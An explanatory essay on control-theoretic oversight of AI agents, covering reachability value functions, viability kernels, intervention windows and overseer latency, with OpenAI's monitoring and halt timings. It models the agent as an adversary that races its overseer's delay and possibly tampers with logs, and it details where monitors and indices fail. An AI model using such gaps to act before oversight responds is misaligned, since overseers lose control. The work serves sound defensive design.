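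V = y − s²/4

This solves the inequality. V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and changes by −s/2 for each extra metre per second of speed, so

H = max over v, min over u, of [ −s − (s/2)(u − v) ] = −s − s + 2s = 0

V does not depend on t, so ∂V/∂t is also zero. The other term, margin − V, equals s²/4, which is never negative. The smaller of the two terms is therefore zero, as the inequality requires.

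A cart moving at speed s cannot avoid failure if its stopping distance, s²/4, equals or exceeds the distance left, since even stopping just as it touches the wall counts as failure. It needs more than 25 metres at 10 m/s and more than 100 metres at 20 m/s.

The tube grows as t₁ increases. A cart travelling at 20 m/s and 90 metres from the wall cannot stop in time, but under full braking it takes 6.8 seconds to hit the wall. It is therefore outside the five-second tube but inside the seven-second tube. With no time limit, the states outside the tube form the viability kernel, from which the overseer can avoid failure forever.

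The gradient of V also gives each side's best response, which Park and Tu (2026) write out in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The defender (here, the overseer) picks the action that achieves the maximum in H, and the attacker (the agent) picks the one that achieves the minimum. V falls as the cart's speed rises, so the overseer should use the full 4 m/s² of braking and the agent the full 2 m/s² of acceleration. Once the overseer has V, it can choose an action without looking ahead, because V already accounts for the future.

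The agent can act freely while V is well above zero, and the overseer needs to intervene only when V gets close to zero. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces or blocks dangerous ones, can apply this rule automatically, but it needs an accurate gradient of V as well as an accurate V. Bernhard points out that an approximation can be close to the true V and still have the wrong gradient, which would lead the filter to choose the wrong action.

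Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on air traffic, where controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft they ran the calculation twice, once with each aircraft as the pursuer, although neither pilot wanted a collision. The dangerous region extended many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. In about 1,600 cases based on data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

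They also checked their program against a chase with a known exact solution. The program divided space into a grid, and its average error was less than 3% of a cell's width. But the error could go in either direction, so the computed tube was very accurate but not a guaranteed over-approximation. The computation such grids require also rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state.

### The time to failure

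V shows whether the agent can force a failure by a given time. The time-to-failure function, T(x), is the shortest time in which the agent could enter F from x if the overseer did nothing, which for the cart means v = 0.

The equation for T comes from the same reasoning as the one for V. If the agent takes the fastest route to F for a short time h, then T must fall by h:

T(x) = h + min over u of T(x + h × f)

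Expanding the right-hand side for small h, as before, gives

1 + min over u of ∇T·f = 0, with T = 0 on F

In other words, T falls by one second every second when the agent heads for F as fast as possible. If the agent can never reach F from some state, T is infinite there and the equation does not apply.

With full acceleration, the cart covers sT + T² metres in T seconds. Setting this equal to y and solving for T gives

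T = ( √(s² + 4y) − s ) / 2

From rest at 100 metres, T is √400 / 2, or 10 seconds. There, each extra metre of distance adds 0.05 seconds to T, and each extra metre per second of speed subtracts 0.5 seconds. The distance is not yet changing and the speed is rising by 2 m/s each second, so ∇T·f = 0.05 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, which satisfies the equation.

The growth bound based on M and L gives a much shorter time. For the cart, M is 2, and L is 1 because each metre per second of speed changes the distance by one metre every second. The bound therefore guarantees only that the cart takes at least ln(1 + 100/2), or 3.9, seconds to reach the wall. It is correct but loose because it allows for any difference in the state to cause further growth, while only the cart's speed moves it closer to the wall.

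The table follows the cart if the agent accelerates as hard as it can from the start.

| Seconds elapsed | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Time to failure (s) | Stopping distance, motor still pushing (m) | Stopping distance, motor cut off (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 2 | 64 | 32 |
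| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

After eight seconds the time to failure is still two seconds, but the overseer can no longer prevent the crash because the cart needs 64 metres to stop and has only 36. An overseer who relied on T alone would think there was still time to act.

The last column shows what happens if the brake also disconnects the motor. The brake is no stronger than before, but the agent can no longer work against it, so the cart slows by the full 4 m/s² and stops within s²/8 metres. If the overseer brakes after eight seconds, the cart needs 32 metres to stop, which leaves four metres to spare.

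Replacing the minimum over u in the equation for T with the maximum over v and minimum over u from H gives the time to failure with the overseer braking. This time can jump between nearby states. At 10 m/s and 24 metres from the wall, the cart hits it after four seconds of full braking. At 25 metres it touches the wall after five seconds, and at 26 metres it never reaches it, so the time jumps from five seconds to infinity. Mitchell and colleagues give such jumps as a reason to compute V instead, because jumps are hard to approximate on a grid. This version of T is also infinite at every safe state, so it does not show how near a safe state is to danger. V is −1, 0 and 1 at the same three distances, and it keeps rising as the cart gets further from the wall.

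The time to failure can still be a convenient trigger for an alarm. Chacon, Chen and Fetecau (2020), in *Safe Coverage of Moving Domains for Vehicles with Second Order Dynamics*, found an exact formula for the time to collision between two vehicles that control their own acceleration. In their simulations, groups of vehicles spread out to cover a square, and any vehicle that came within five seconds of a possible collision switched to avoiding it. This cut collisions from 51 to zero with 16 vehicles, and from 146 to two with 25. The safety guarantee applies only to pairs of vehicles, so a vehicle that avoids one neighbour may run into another.

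### What the method assumes

The first requirement is that the dynamics are known. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) observes that the dynamics enter the inequality only through H, so an error in f makes both H and the boundary between safe and doomed states wrong. For example, if wet rails reduce the brake's maximum deceleration from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s², the cart's stopping distance doubles. The proof by Mitchell and colleagues also requires the dynamics to have a Lipschitz constant, which rules out sudden jumps, but the step-by-step formula does not.

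The limits on both sides' actions must also be correct. If the motor could reach 4 m/s² instead of 2, it could cancel out the brake and make any cart moving towards the wall hit it.

The standard method also treats any entry into F as a failure, however brief. This is right for a crash but too strict for some limits. For example, a battery can briefly go outside its recommended range with some wear. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) lets a system break its less important limits for a total time that the user chooses, by including the time already used in the state.

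Finally, the overseer must know the exact state. Suppose the cart is 33 metres from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. It needs 36 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. If a faulty sensor shows 11 m/s, the overseer calculates a stopping distance of about 30 metres and thinks the cart is safe.

In one set of simulations in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026), a drone had to fly past an obstacle in the worst possible wind, with only a noisy estimate of its own position. A safety filter that treated the estimate as exact let the drone hit the obstacle in 70.8% of 2,000 runs. Paudel and Borquez then made the uncertainty part of the state, enlarged F in proportion to it, and treated unexpected sensor readings as moves by an opponent. This reduced collisions to 1.55% of runs with a moderate enlargement and to zero with a larger one.

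The improvement made the filter more cautious. In a separate chase between two vehicles with deliberately noisy sensors, it stepped in during more than 90% of runs. The guarantee is also weaker than the original. With the larger enlargement, the chance of being outside F is at least 98.9% at any given moment, but Paudel and Borquez do not prove a figure for a whole run. They also assume that the errors follow a bell curve of known width. That may be reasonable for sensor noise, but not when an AI agent can alter the logs its overseer reads.

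## Viability kernels and the point of no return

After eight seconds of full acceleration, the cart had not yet crashed, but the overseer could no longer prevent the crash. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in the 1970s, distinguishes states like this one from states where there is still time to act.

### The kernel and the actions that preserve it

In its simplest form the theory has one controller and no opponent. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system out of F for ever:

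Viab = { x₀ : some course of action gives x(t) ∉ F at every time t ≥ 0 }

*Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1989) defines the viability kernel as the largest closed set of permitted states in which the controller can always keep the system. (A closed set includes its own boundary.) Under the paper's conditions on the dynamics, this is the set of all states from which the system can stay safe for ever. From any such state, the system can move to another state with the same property, so it never has to leave the set. Outside the kernel, the system fails within a finite time whatever the controller does, as *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out.

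*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A spaceship hovers at one of four heights, numbered 1 to 4 from the top, and crashes if it reaches 5. At each step it can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels, and gravity is stronger near the ground. At 4 the ship is still in the air, but no sequence of thrusts can save it, so the kernel is {1, 2, 3}. At 3 only one of the three actions avoids a crash, and the ship can never climb back to 1 or 2. Heim and colleagues measure a state's room for error by the number of safe actions left.

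The regulation map lists the safe actions for each state. In discrete time, an action is safe if the next state is still in the viability kernel; in continuous time, it is safe if it does not push the state across the kernel's boundary. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls an action "critical" if it takes the system from inside the kernel to outside it. That action is the point of no return, though the visible failure may come much later.

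How much later depends partly on how quickly the controller's response builds up. Aubin and Frankowska work through a case in which consumption of a scarce good, x, grows in proportion to itself while a price, u, holds it back:

dx/dt = ax − u

Consumption must stay below a ceiling, b. If the price could jump, it would be enough to raise it at the last moment. But if the price can rise no faster than a rate c, there is a "last warning" level beyond which even the fastest rise comes too late. For a price that starts at zero, that level is

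(c/a²)(1 − e^(−a²b/c))

With a = 1, b = 10 and c = 2, this comes to 1.99, so the price has to start rising when consumption is only about a fifth of the ceiling.

The exit function gives the time at which the state first leaves the permitted set, and is infinite if it never does. If the controller acts optimally, the exit time is infinite from every state in the kernel and finite from every state outside it. If the price stays at zero, consumption takes another 1.6 units of time to grow from 1.99 to the ceiling of 10. An alarm set at the ceiling does not sound during that time, although it is already too late to prevent the exit.

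### Three meanings of "safe"

When an agent and an overseer both act on the system, "safe state" can mean three different things. Each meaning gives a different distance from the wall for the cart at 16 m/s.

| Meaning of "safe" | Distance needed at 16 m/s |
|---|---|
| The system has not failed yet | More than 0 m |
| The overseer can prevent failure if the agent cooperates | More than 32 m |
| The overseer can prevent failure whatever the agent does | More than 64 m |

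Aubin's kernel gives the 32-metre answer if we treat the motor and the brake as one controller. It is the wrong set to rely on when the agent may be hostile, because it guarantees safety only if both are used correctly.

Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, study the case with an opponent. One player, Ursule, tries to bring the state to a target, and the other, Victor, tries to keep it away. The discriminating kernel is the set of states from which Victor can avoid the target forever, whatever Ursule does. If the agent is Ursule and the overseer is Victor, this kernel corresponds to the 64-metre answer.

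This definition gives Victor the advantage of seeing Ursule's current move before he answers it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives that advantage to the agent instead, so the resulting safe set is never larger and can be smaller, as with the overseer who could block only one of two network connections. From here on, K is this more cautious set, in which the overseer commits first. It contains the states where the value function V, computed with no time limit, is above zero. Its boundary is the zero level of V, which for the cart is the curve y = s²/4.

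Once the state leaves K, the overseer can no longer guarantee safety, but failure is not certain because the outcome depends on what the agent does. For example, at 16 m/s and 50 metres from the wall, the cart still stops in time if the motor happens to cut out. *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) constructs a game with starting points from which the player trying to stay safe cannot guarantee safety, and the opponent cannot guarantee success either if its strategy has to vary continuously with the state. An overseer who wants a guarantee has to treat such states as unsafe.

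### Finding the kernel by elimination

If there are finitely many states and actions, a computer can find K by pruning. It starts with all the states outside F. In each round it deletes every state from which the overseer has no action that is sure to keep the next state in the remaining set:

K₀ = all states outside F

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : for some v, f(x, u, v) is in Kₙ for every u }

Cardaliaguet and colleagues give the same procedure for the case where Victor sees Ursule's move before choosing his own. The condition then becomes "for every u, there is some v".

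The procedure stops at the first round that deletes nothing. Every earlier round deletes at least one state, so if there are N states at the start, there are at most N such rounds. From any state that remains, the overseer can keep the system in the set forever by choosing a suitable action at each step. If the procedure deletes a state in round k, the agent can force the system from that state into F within k steps.

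Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, used a version that deletes state-action pairs, which produces the regulation map as well as the kernel. They applied it to two simple models of a running animal, on an 800-by-800 grid of pairs. An action that avoided a fall on the next stride nearly always left the runner able to keep running indefinitely, so the pruning removed almost nothing. Other systems have many more states from which failure is unavoidable, and only the calculation shows whether a given system is one of them.

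With a continuous range of states, the pruning may never finish. Cardaliaguet and colleagues therefore replace continuous time with short steps and add a small allowance for the error this causes. They prove that the result approaches the true kernel as the steps get shorter. But the allowance favours Victor, so at any given step length the computed set contains the whole true kernel and possibly some states outside it. An overseer should instead use a set that may leave out some of the kernel but includes nothing outside it.

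### An account with a slow freeze

A simple bank account illustrates the whole calculation. It holds a whole number of units from 0 to 5 and receives no deposits. The agent may spend up to 2 units per step, and the system fails if the balance falls below 1. The overseer can order a freeze, but it takes effect one step later, so anything the agent spends in the step when the freeze is ordered still goes through.

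The state consists of the balance and whether the account is open or frozen, which makes twelve states. The two with a balance of 0 are in F, so the pruning starts with the other ten.

In the first round, the computer deletes the states in which the account is open with 1 or 2 units, because the agent can empty it before any freeze takes effect. The frozen states all remain, since nothing can change them. The state in which the account is open with 3 units also remains, because if the overseer orders a freeze, the worst result is a frozen account with 1 unit.

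The second round deletes nothing. With 3 or 4 units, the overseer can order a freeze and end up with at least 1 or 2, respectively. With 5 units, even waiting is safe, because the balance cannot fall below 3 in one step. The pruning therefore stops, and the kernel for an open account is {3, 4, 5}.

| Balance of the open account | Steps to failure if nobody intervenes | Lowest balance the overseer can guarantee | Safe actions for the overseer |
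|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Wait or order the freeze |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Order the freeze |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Order the freeze |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

If the margin is the balance itself, the third column is V, which is above zero exactly on the kernel. The last column is the regulation map. At 5 units, the overseer can guarantee a balance of 3 by ordering the freeze immediately, or let the agent work for one more step and still guarantee 1.

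Waiting at 4 units is a critical action because the agent could bring the balance down to 2, which is not a failure but lets it empty the account in the next step. If the overseer could see each request before deciding, waiting at 4 would be safe whenever the agent asked for no more than 1 unit. The kernel would stay the same, because ordering a freeze at 3 or 4 already prevents failure whatever the agent requests, and no action guarantees this at 1 or 2.

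### Viability theory applied to AI agents

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses viability theory to monitor AI agents that stay within their permissions but become unsafe as their behaviour drifts. The state in its Agent Viability Framework is therefore a set of statistics about recent behaviour, rather than something like a bank balance. One statistic measures how far the agent's mix of tool calls and outcomes has moved from a reference mix. Another measures how unequally the system blocks requests from different groups of customers, and a third measures how erratic the software that adjusts the drift limits has become.

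Each statistic has a limit. Its margin is 1 when there is no sign of trouble, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The viability index is a weighted average of the margins, each of which the formula caps at −1 and 1:

VI = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin

To predict when the index will reach zero, the software fits a straight line to its last 50 values. If the slope of the line, b, is negative, the estimated time left is

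t* = −VI / b

Marín and Chaudhary present t* as an approximation to Aubin's exit function. They assume local linearity, meaning that the average index keeps falling in a nearly straight line until it reaches zero. If the fall speeds up, the system crosses the boundary sooner than t* predicts. An optional check warns when a curve fits the recent values much better than a line, but it does not correct the estimate.

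Averaging the margins causes a further error, because two healthy margins can hide a failing one. In a worked example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, the index is 0.760 and t* is 1,219 further applications, but the fairness margin would reach zero after about 181 more. At application 500, the agent would already have broken the fairness limit, but the index would still be about 0.63.

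Marín and Chaudhary call t* conservative because the index cannot reach zero before at least one margin does. But this makes t* unsafe for an overseer, because it overstates the time left. They acknowledge the problem and suggest a separate prediction for each limit. Their software also does not depend on t* alone. In the example, it intervenes at application 300 because the gap between the groups has passed a separate target.

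Even a separate prediction for each limit would not be a reachability bound because, like any test, it covers only past behaviour. Suppose the agent in the account example has spent nothing for 50 steps and the balance is 2. An index based on its spending would be flat and predict no crossing, yet the agent can empty the account in one step. In a similar example of theirs, an agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 at which a second approval is necessary. The index stays near 0.91 throughout, and a separate rule about sequences of transfers blocks the fifth.

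The framework includes a theorem about a viability kernel whose regulation map allows the software to tighten its limits, leave them alone or stop the agent. Under the theorem, there is always a way to remain viable, because stopping is always allowed and every stopped state counts as viable. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak". In the account example, the same reasoning would make a balance of 2 safe because the overseer can order a freeze there, even though the agent can empty the account before the freeze takes effect. To stay within the limits without stopping the agent, the software would have to tighten them fast enough to outpace the drift, which Marín and Chaudhary assume but do not prove.

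Most of the rest is design choice, including the weights, the limits and the central rule, which allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity exceeds its estimated hidden risk by a margin. The rule that the software may tighten limits but never loosen them is also a choice, made for good reason. It prevents an attacker from tricking the software into relaxing its limits, but it also means a person has to step in when they become too strict.

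Marín and Chaudhary report no empirical evaluation. They give no measured detection rates, false alarm rates or delays, and the numbers in their examples are assumed. They judge that the framework would cover two of eleven documented agent failures well, eight partly and one poorly, but they base this on argument and did not run the cases. The framework may give useful early warning of slow drift, but it does not provide a viability kernel's guarantee because it has no model of what the agent can do to its environment.

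### Whose limits, and where to stop

The account example depends on two assumptions that don't always hold: that everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and that a frozen account is a safe place to stop.

Suppose the finance team wants the balance to stay at 1 or more, while the purchasing team insists that nobody ever freeze the account, because suppliers would go unpaid. The overseer could satisfy either team alone if the account starts open with 3 units or more, but no starting balance allows the overseer to satisfy both. With frozen states added to F, the pruning deletes balances of 1 and 2 in the first round, 3 and 4 in the second and 5 in the third, which leaves nothing. Analysts therefore have to combine the limits before computing the kernel, because computing a kernel for each team and taking the overlap can give the wrong result. They may find that no overseer can keep to all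 the limits.

In *Qualitative Differential Games*, Aubin (1988) studied games in which each player's constraints depend on the other player's state. The mathematics can therefore handle more than one set of limits, but people must still write down each set and decide which team should give way if the sets conflict.

The empty kernel also shows what can happen without a safe way to stop, although a kernel does not strictly require a state of rest. The runner that Heim and Spröwitz modelled never stands still, but it is viable as long as it can keep running. But a safe resting state makes a kernel easier to establish. In *Viability kernel computation*, Mullier, Chapoutot and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2016) start from an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain, and add the states that settle into it. Those states belong to the kernel if they do not pass through F before reaching the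 equilibrium.

If stopping the agent is harmful, the overseer needs another action that can keep the system safe indefinitely, and people can often create one. For example, the company could let staff pay suppliers from a second account while the first is frozen. The purchasing team would then have no reason to forbid a freeze, and the kernel for the open account would again be {3, 4, 5}.

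## The intervention window

With 2 units in the account, an instant freeze would have prevented failure, but a freeze that arrived one step late could not. Every real overseer has some delay, and the agent can keep acting while it lasts. The forward reachable set shows where the agent could take the system during the delay, and the viability kernel, K, shows whether the overseer could still prevent failure from there. Together they define the intervention window of a state x:

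W(x) = the longest τ for which every state the agent can reach from x within τ lies in K

If the overseer's latency is at most W, the system is still in K when the response takes effect, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. If it is longer, the agent can take the system out of K before the response takes effect, and from there it can force a failure.

The intervention window W is never longer than the time to failure, because the kernel K contains no failed states. Overestimating the reachable set or underestimating the kernel is safe, because either error makes the computed W shorter than the true one.

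### Calculating the window

For the cart at rest 100 metres from the wall, the agent's worst course is full acceleration at 2 m/s². After τ seconds the cart has covered τ² metres and is moving at 2τ m/s. If the motor keeps pushing against the brake, the cart then needs another (2τ)²/4 = τ² metres to stop. Both distances have to fit into the 100 metres:

τ² + τ² = 100, so τ = √50, or about 7.1 seconds

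If the brake also disconnects the motor, the stopping distance falls to τ²/2, and

τ² + τ²/2 = 1.5τ² = 100, so τ is about 8.2 seconds

The time to failure is 10 seconds in both cases, so an overseer who relied on it could brake two or three seconds too late. (Strictly, the delay has to be slightly shorter than W, since touching the wall counts as failure.)

Subtracting a fixed allowance from the time to failure would not solve the problem. With the motor still pushing, the same reasoning for a cart at distance y and speed s gives

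W = ( √(s² + 2V) − s ) / 2, where V = y − s²/4

A cart at rest 25 metres from the wall and a cart moving at 15 m/s 100 metres away both have a time to failure of five seconds. The window is 3.5 seconds for the first and 1.3 seconds for the second, because the faster cart needs much more room to stop.

In the small bank account example, the agent can spend up to 2 units per step, and the intervention window is measured in steps. If a freeze works instantly, K contains every balance of 1 or more.

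| Balance of the open account | Steps to failure | W in steps, with an instant freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An overseer whose freeze takes one step to arrive needs W to be at least 1, which leaves balances of 3, 4 and 5. Pruning produced the same kernel when the delay was part of the dynamics. An analyst can therefore include the delay in the dynamics or compare it with W, but doing both would count the delay twice.

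### Checks at intervals

Many overseers look at the state only every Δ seconds. If the overseer lets the agent continue at one check, the next chance to respond comes Δ seconds later, and the response takes another τ seconds to take effect. Letting the agent continue is therefore safe only if

Δ + τ ≤ W(x)

If W is less than Δ + τ at a check, the overseer has to intervene immediately. The intervention still arrives in time because W cannot fall by more than Δ between checks, so if W was at least Δ + τ at the last check, it is at least τ now. At the first check, W has to be at least τ.

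If a cart's overseer checks every second and has a latency of three seconds, the agent may continue only while W is at least four seconds. Under full acceleration from rest, W falls from 7.1 seconds to 4.1 after three seconds and 3.1 after four. The overseer then orders the brake. When it takes effect at seven seconds, the cart is 51 metres from the wall and needs 49 to stop. An overseer who waited until W fell below three would give the order one second later, and the cart would crash.

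In the bank account, with a check at every step and a freeze that takes one step, waiting is safe only where W is at least 2. W reaches 2 only at a balance of 5, which matches the regulation map.

Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, make the same allowance for robots. At each check, their safety filter considers every state the robot could reach before the next check. They simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over without constant correction. The Segway had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. A filter that ignored the gap between checks succeeded at 40 checks a second but failed at 20. It also failed when commands took effect 30 milliseconds late. The filter that allowed for the reachable states kept the Segway within its limits.

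### What control theory proves about delay

Control engineers call the lag between a command and its effect "input delay". A safety filter cannot take back commands it has already sent, so for the first τ seconds, as Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) put it in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, it "has no authority". A new command will act on the state the system is in τ seconds from now. The filter should therefore judge the command by this predicted state:

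x_p(t) = x(t + τ)

The filter finds x_p by running the dynamics forward from the present state, using the commands already sent but not yet in effect. New commands affect this predicted state immediately, so methods designed for systems without delay can be applied to it.

*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) proves this for control barrier functions. A control barrier function, h, is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. The controller must keep h from falling faster than a permitted rate, which shrinks to zero as h does, so the state cannot cross the boundary. The paper shows that a controller that meets this condition at the predicted state keeps the system safe forever, provided that the commands already sent when the controller starts keep the system safe for the first τ seconds.

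The system has to start far enough inside the safe set. Singletary and colleagues also assume this and note that nothing can keep the system safe otherwise. For an AI agent, this means W must be at least τ at the start.

These theorems work with a single predicted state because only the controller's own commands move the system. An AI agent's overseer, however, does not know what the agent will do during the delay. Molnar and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a simulated car that follows a human driver and responds to commands after one second. Their controller at first assumed that the driver ahead would drive at a constant speed, and it kept a safe distance only until that driver braked.

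They then assumed only that the driver's acceleration or braking could not exceed a limit, ā. After a delay of τ, the prediction can be wrong by at most āτ in speed and āτ²/2 in position. With a limit of 2.5 m/s² and a delay of one second, the maximum errors are 2.5 m/s and 1.25 metres. Doubling the delay would double the maximum speed error and quadruple the maximum position error. A controller that allowed for these errors kept a safe distance, though the gap was slightly larger. The two error bounds describe a forward reachable set for the other driver, so the method resembles the calculation of W.

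The estimate of the delay can also be wrong. Kiss and colleagues simulated a car whose filter assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds when the true delay was 1.2 seconds, and the car came too close to the one ahead. They treat such errors as a disturbance to the controller of size at most δ, and add a safety margin μ that is largest at the boundary of the safe set. If δ is no larger than μ at the boundary, the system provably stays in the safe set. If δ is larger, the system stays in an enlarged set that grows with δ. With the margin added, the simulated car kept a safe distance even though its filter still assumed half the true delay. The result for larger errors helps an overseer only if the enlarged set still lies outside F.

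### Messages that can arrive late

Software often changes state when an event occurs rather than continuously. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay*, studied controllers that send each other messages about such events. They call an event "delay-robust" if the system behaves correctly however late the message about it arrives, and "delay-critical" otherwise. Their test classifies the events for a given set of controllers, so engineers can reserve fast connections for delay-critical events.

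In a later paper, *Delay-Robustness in Distributed Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems Based on Supervisor Localization* (2018), the same group added a clock and computed the longest delay the system can tolerate for each message. The algorithm tries a delay of one tick, then two, and so on, and stops at the first failure, because a system that cannot tolerate one delay cannot tolerate a longer one. The result is similar to a window measured in ticks, but the requirement is stricter than staying out of F, because the system must behave exactly as it would without the delay.

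One of their examples is a transformer that an operator can switch between manual and automatic control. A report that the voltage has risen too far must reach the operator's controller within a limited time, but a message that an adjustment has failed can arrive arbitrarily late, because the switch to automatic mode stays locked until then.

Approvals and stop orders differ in the same way. If an agent needs approval before each payment, a late approval only delays the payment. If the agent may pay until someone stops it, a late stop order can allow any number of payments, so the order has to arrive within W.

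### How long intervention takes in practice

Latency has three parts:

τ = detection + decision + actuation

Detection is the time from the sign of trouble to an alarm. Decision is the time someone takes to choose a response, and actuation is the time that response takes to work. When the overseer checks at intervals, Δ covers the wait for the next check and τ covers everything after it.

OpenAI published figures for all three parts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

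Actuation is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company also included this halt among the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. Some of these permissions are cached, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

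If each part took as long as these figures allow, the total would be 60 minutes and 35 seconds, with actuation taking about 1% of it. An agent that makes ten tool calls a second could make 350 calls in 35 seconds and more than 36,000 over the whole period. Making the halt immediate would therefore help little if the overseer still needed an hour to detect the problem and decide.

Automation can shorten the time it takes to decide whether to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitors can automatically pause a job when the risk is high enough. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also stops a training job automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring before the human response.

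None of this puts an upper limit on detection time, because the first 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system flags the activity, and it may miss something. Those 30 minutes are also a target, and the 30 minutes for a decision are an allowance rather than a measurement of how long people take. Halting a model's output does not stop anything its earlier commands have already started, such as a program running on another computer.

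### A window made of events

A guardrail that checks each action before it runs can measure its intervention window in actions instead of seconds. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents such a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. Its window begins with the first action that no legitimate reading of the user's request explains and ends with the violating action.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send money to a number found in a chat. At step 6 the agent selects a different recipient, which opens the window. At step 9 it presses "Confirm", which would complete the transfer. The guardrail must block the agent at some step from 6 to 9. Training did not penalize blocking early within the window, but it penalized missing the final action twice as heavily as blocking before the window opened.

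MobileGrail takes a median of 4.7 seconds to check an action on a phone. The action does not run until the check finishes, so the delay does not use up the intervention window. If the agent kept acting at one step per second during the check, the result for step 6 would arrive after the money was gone.

W covers everything the agent could do next, whereas MobileGrail's window belongs to one run and ends at whichever action commits the violation. W also does not depend on whether the agent has done anything wrong, so an overseer with a long latency may have to stop a well-behaved agent because it has come too close to the edge of K. MobileGrail's window opens only once there is evidence to justify blocking, which protects honest tasks but leaves less time.

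On a benchmark of 210 unsafe runs, each paired with a harmless one, the guardrail intercepted 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model without the special training. Premature interventions fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. These improvements are useful, but the guardrail still misses almost a quarter of violations, so it does not meet the condition behind W that the intervention works every time.

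### When stopping is unsafe

For some systems, halting the agent is itself dangerous. Switching off a Segway's controller makes it fall over. Suppose that an agent runs the pumps of a water tank that overflows at 20 cubic metres and now holds 10. At worst, the agent can make the level rise by 2 cubic metres a minute. If the overseer cuts the agent off, the pumps stop and the level still rises by 1 cubic metre a minute until staff start a backup pump, which takes five minutes. The tank stays within its limit if

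10 + 2τ + 5 ≤ 20

W is therefore 2.5 minutes, half the time to failure. If the backup pump took twelve minutes to start, halting the agent would make the tank overflow, even if the overseer did so immediately. The overseer would need to have the backup pump running before letting the agent take over, so that the pump could work as soon as the agent stopped.

Singletary and colleagues use a backup controller that steers the system to a small region already known to be safe. They count a state as safe if the controller can bring the system from there to the region without it entering a forbidden state. Mullier and colleagues similarly build a kernel outwards from an equilibrium. If the agent can interfere while the backup controller is working, the calculation must also cover the agent's actions.

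OpenAI designed Control Room to allow no further output if it fails or someone tampers with it. That is reasonable for a training run, which can usually resume later. If an agent is running the pumps, the same automatic halt could cause the overflow.

### The argument for a guarantee

The whole argument rests on six premises:

1. The state includes everything on which harm depends.
2. The modelled actions include everything the agent can do, at the fastest rate at which it can do it.
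3. The computed reachable set contains the true one, and the computed kernel lies inside the true one.
4. Latency never exceeds τ, W is at least τ at the first check, and the overseer lets the agent continue only when Δ + τ ≤ W.
5. The intervention has the effect that the model assumes.
6. F covers the harms that matter.

These premises imply that none of those harms occurs, whatever the agent does. The first four imply that the system is still in K when the intervention takes effect. The fifth implies that the overseer can keep it out of F from then on, and the sixth implies that staying out of F is enough to prevent those harms.

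The cart example shows how much an error in one premise can matter. For a cart at rest, an overseer who trusts the original model calculates a window of 7.1 seconds, assuming the motor keeps pushing during braking.

| What the model gets wrong | Premise | True window (s) |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out speed, and the cart is already moving at 4 m/s | 1 | 5.2 |
| The motor can reach 3 m/s², not 2 | 2 | 4.1 |
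| The brake can reach only 3 m/s², not 4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| A person is standing 20 metres in front of the wall | 6 | 6.3 |

An overseer who needed 6.5 seconds would wrongly judge the cart safe in all four cases, even though the arithmetic was correct.

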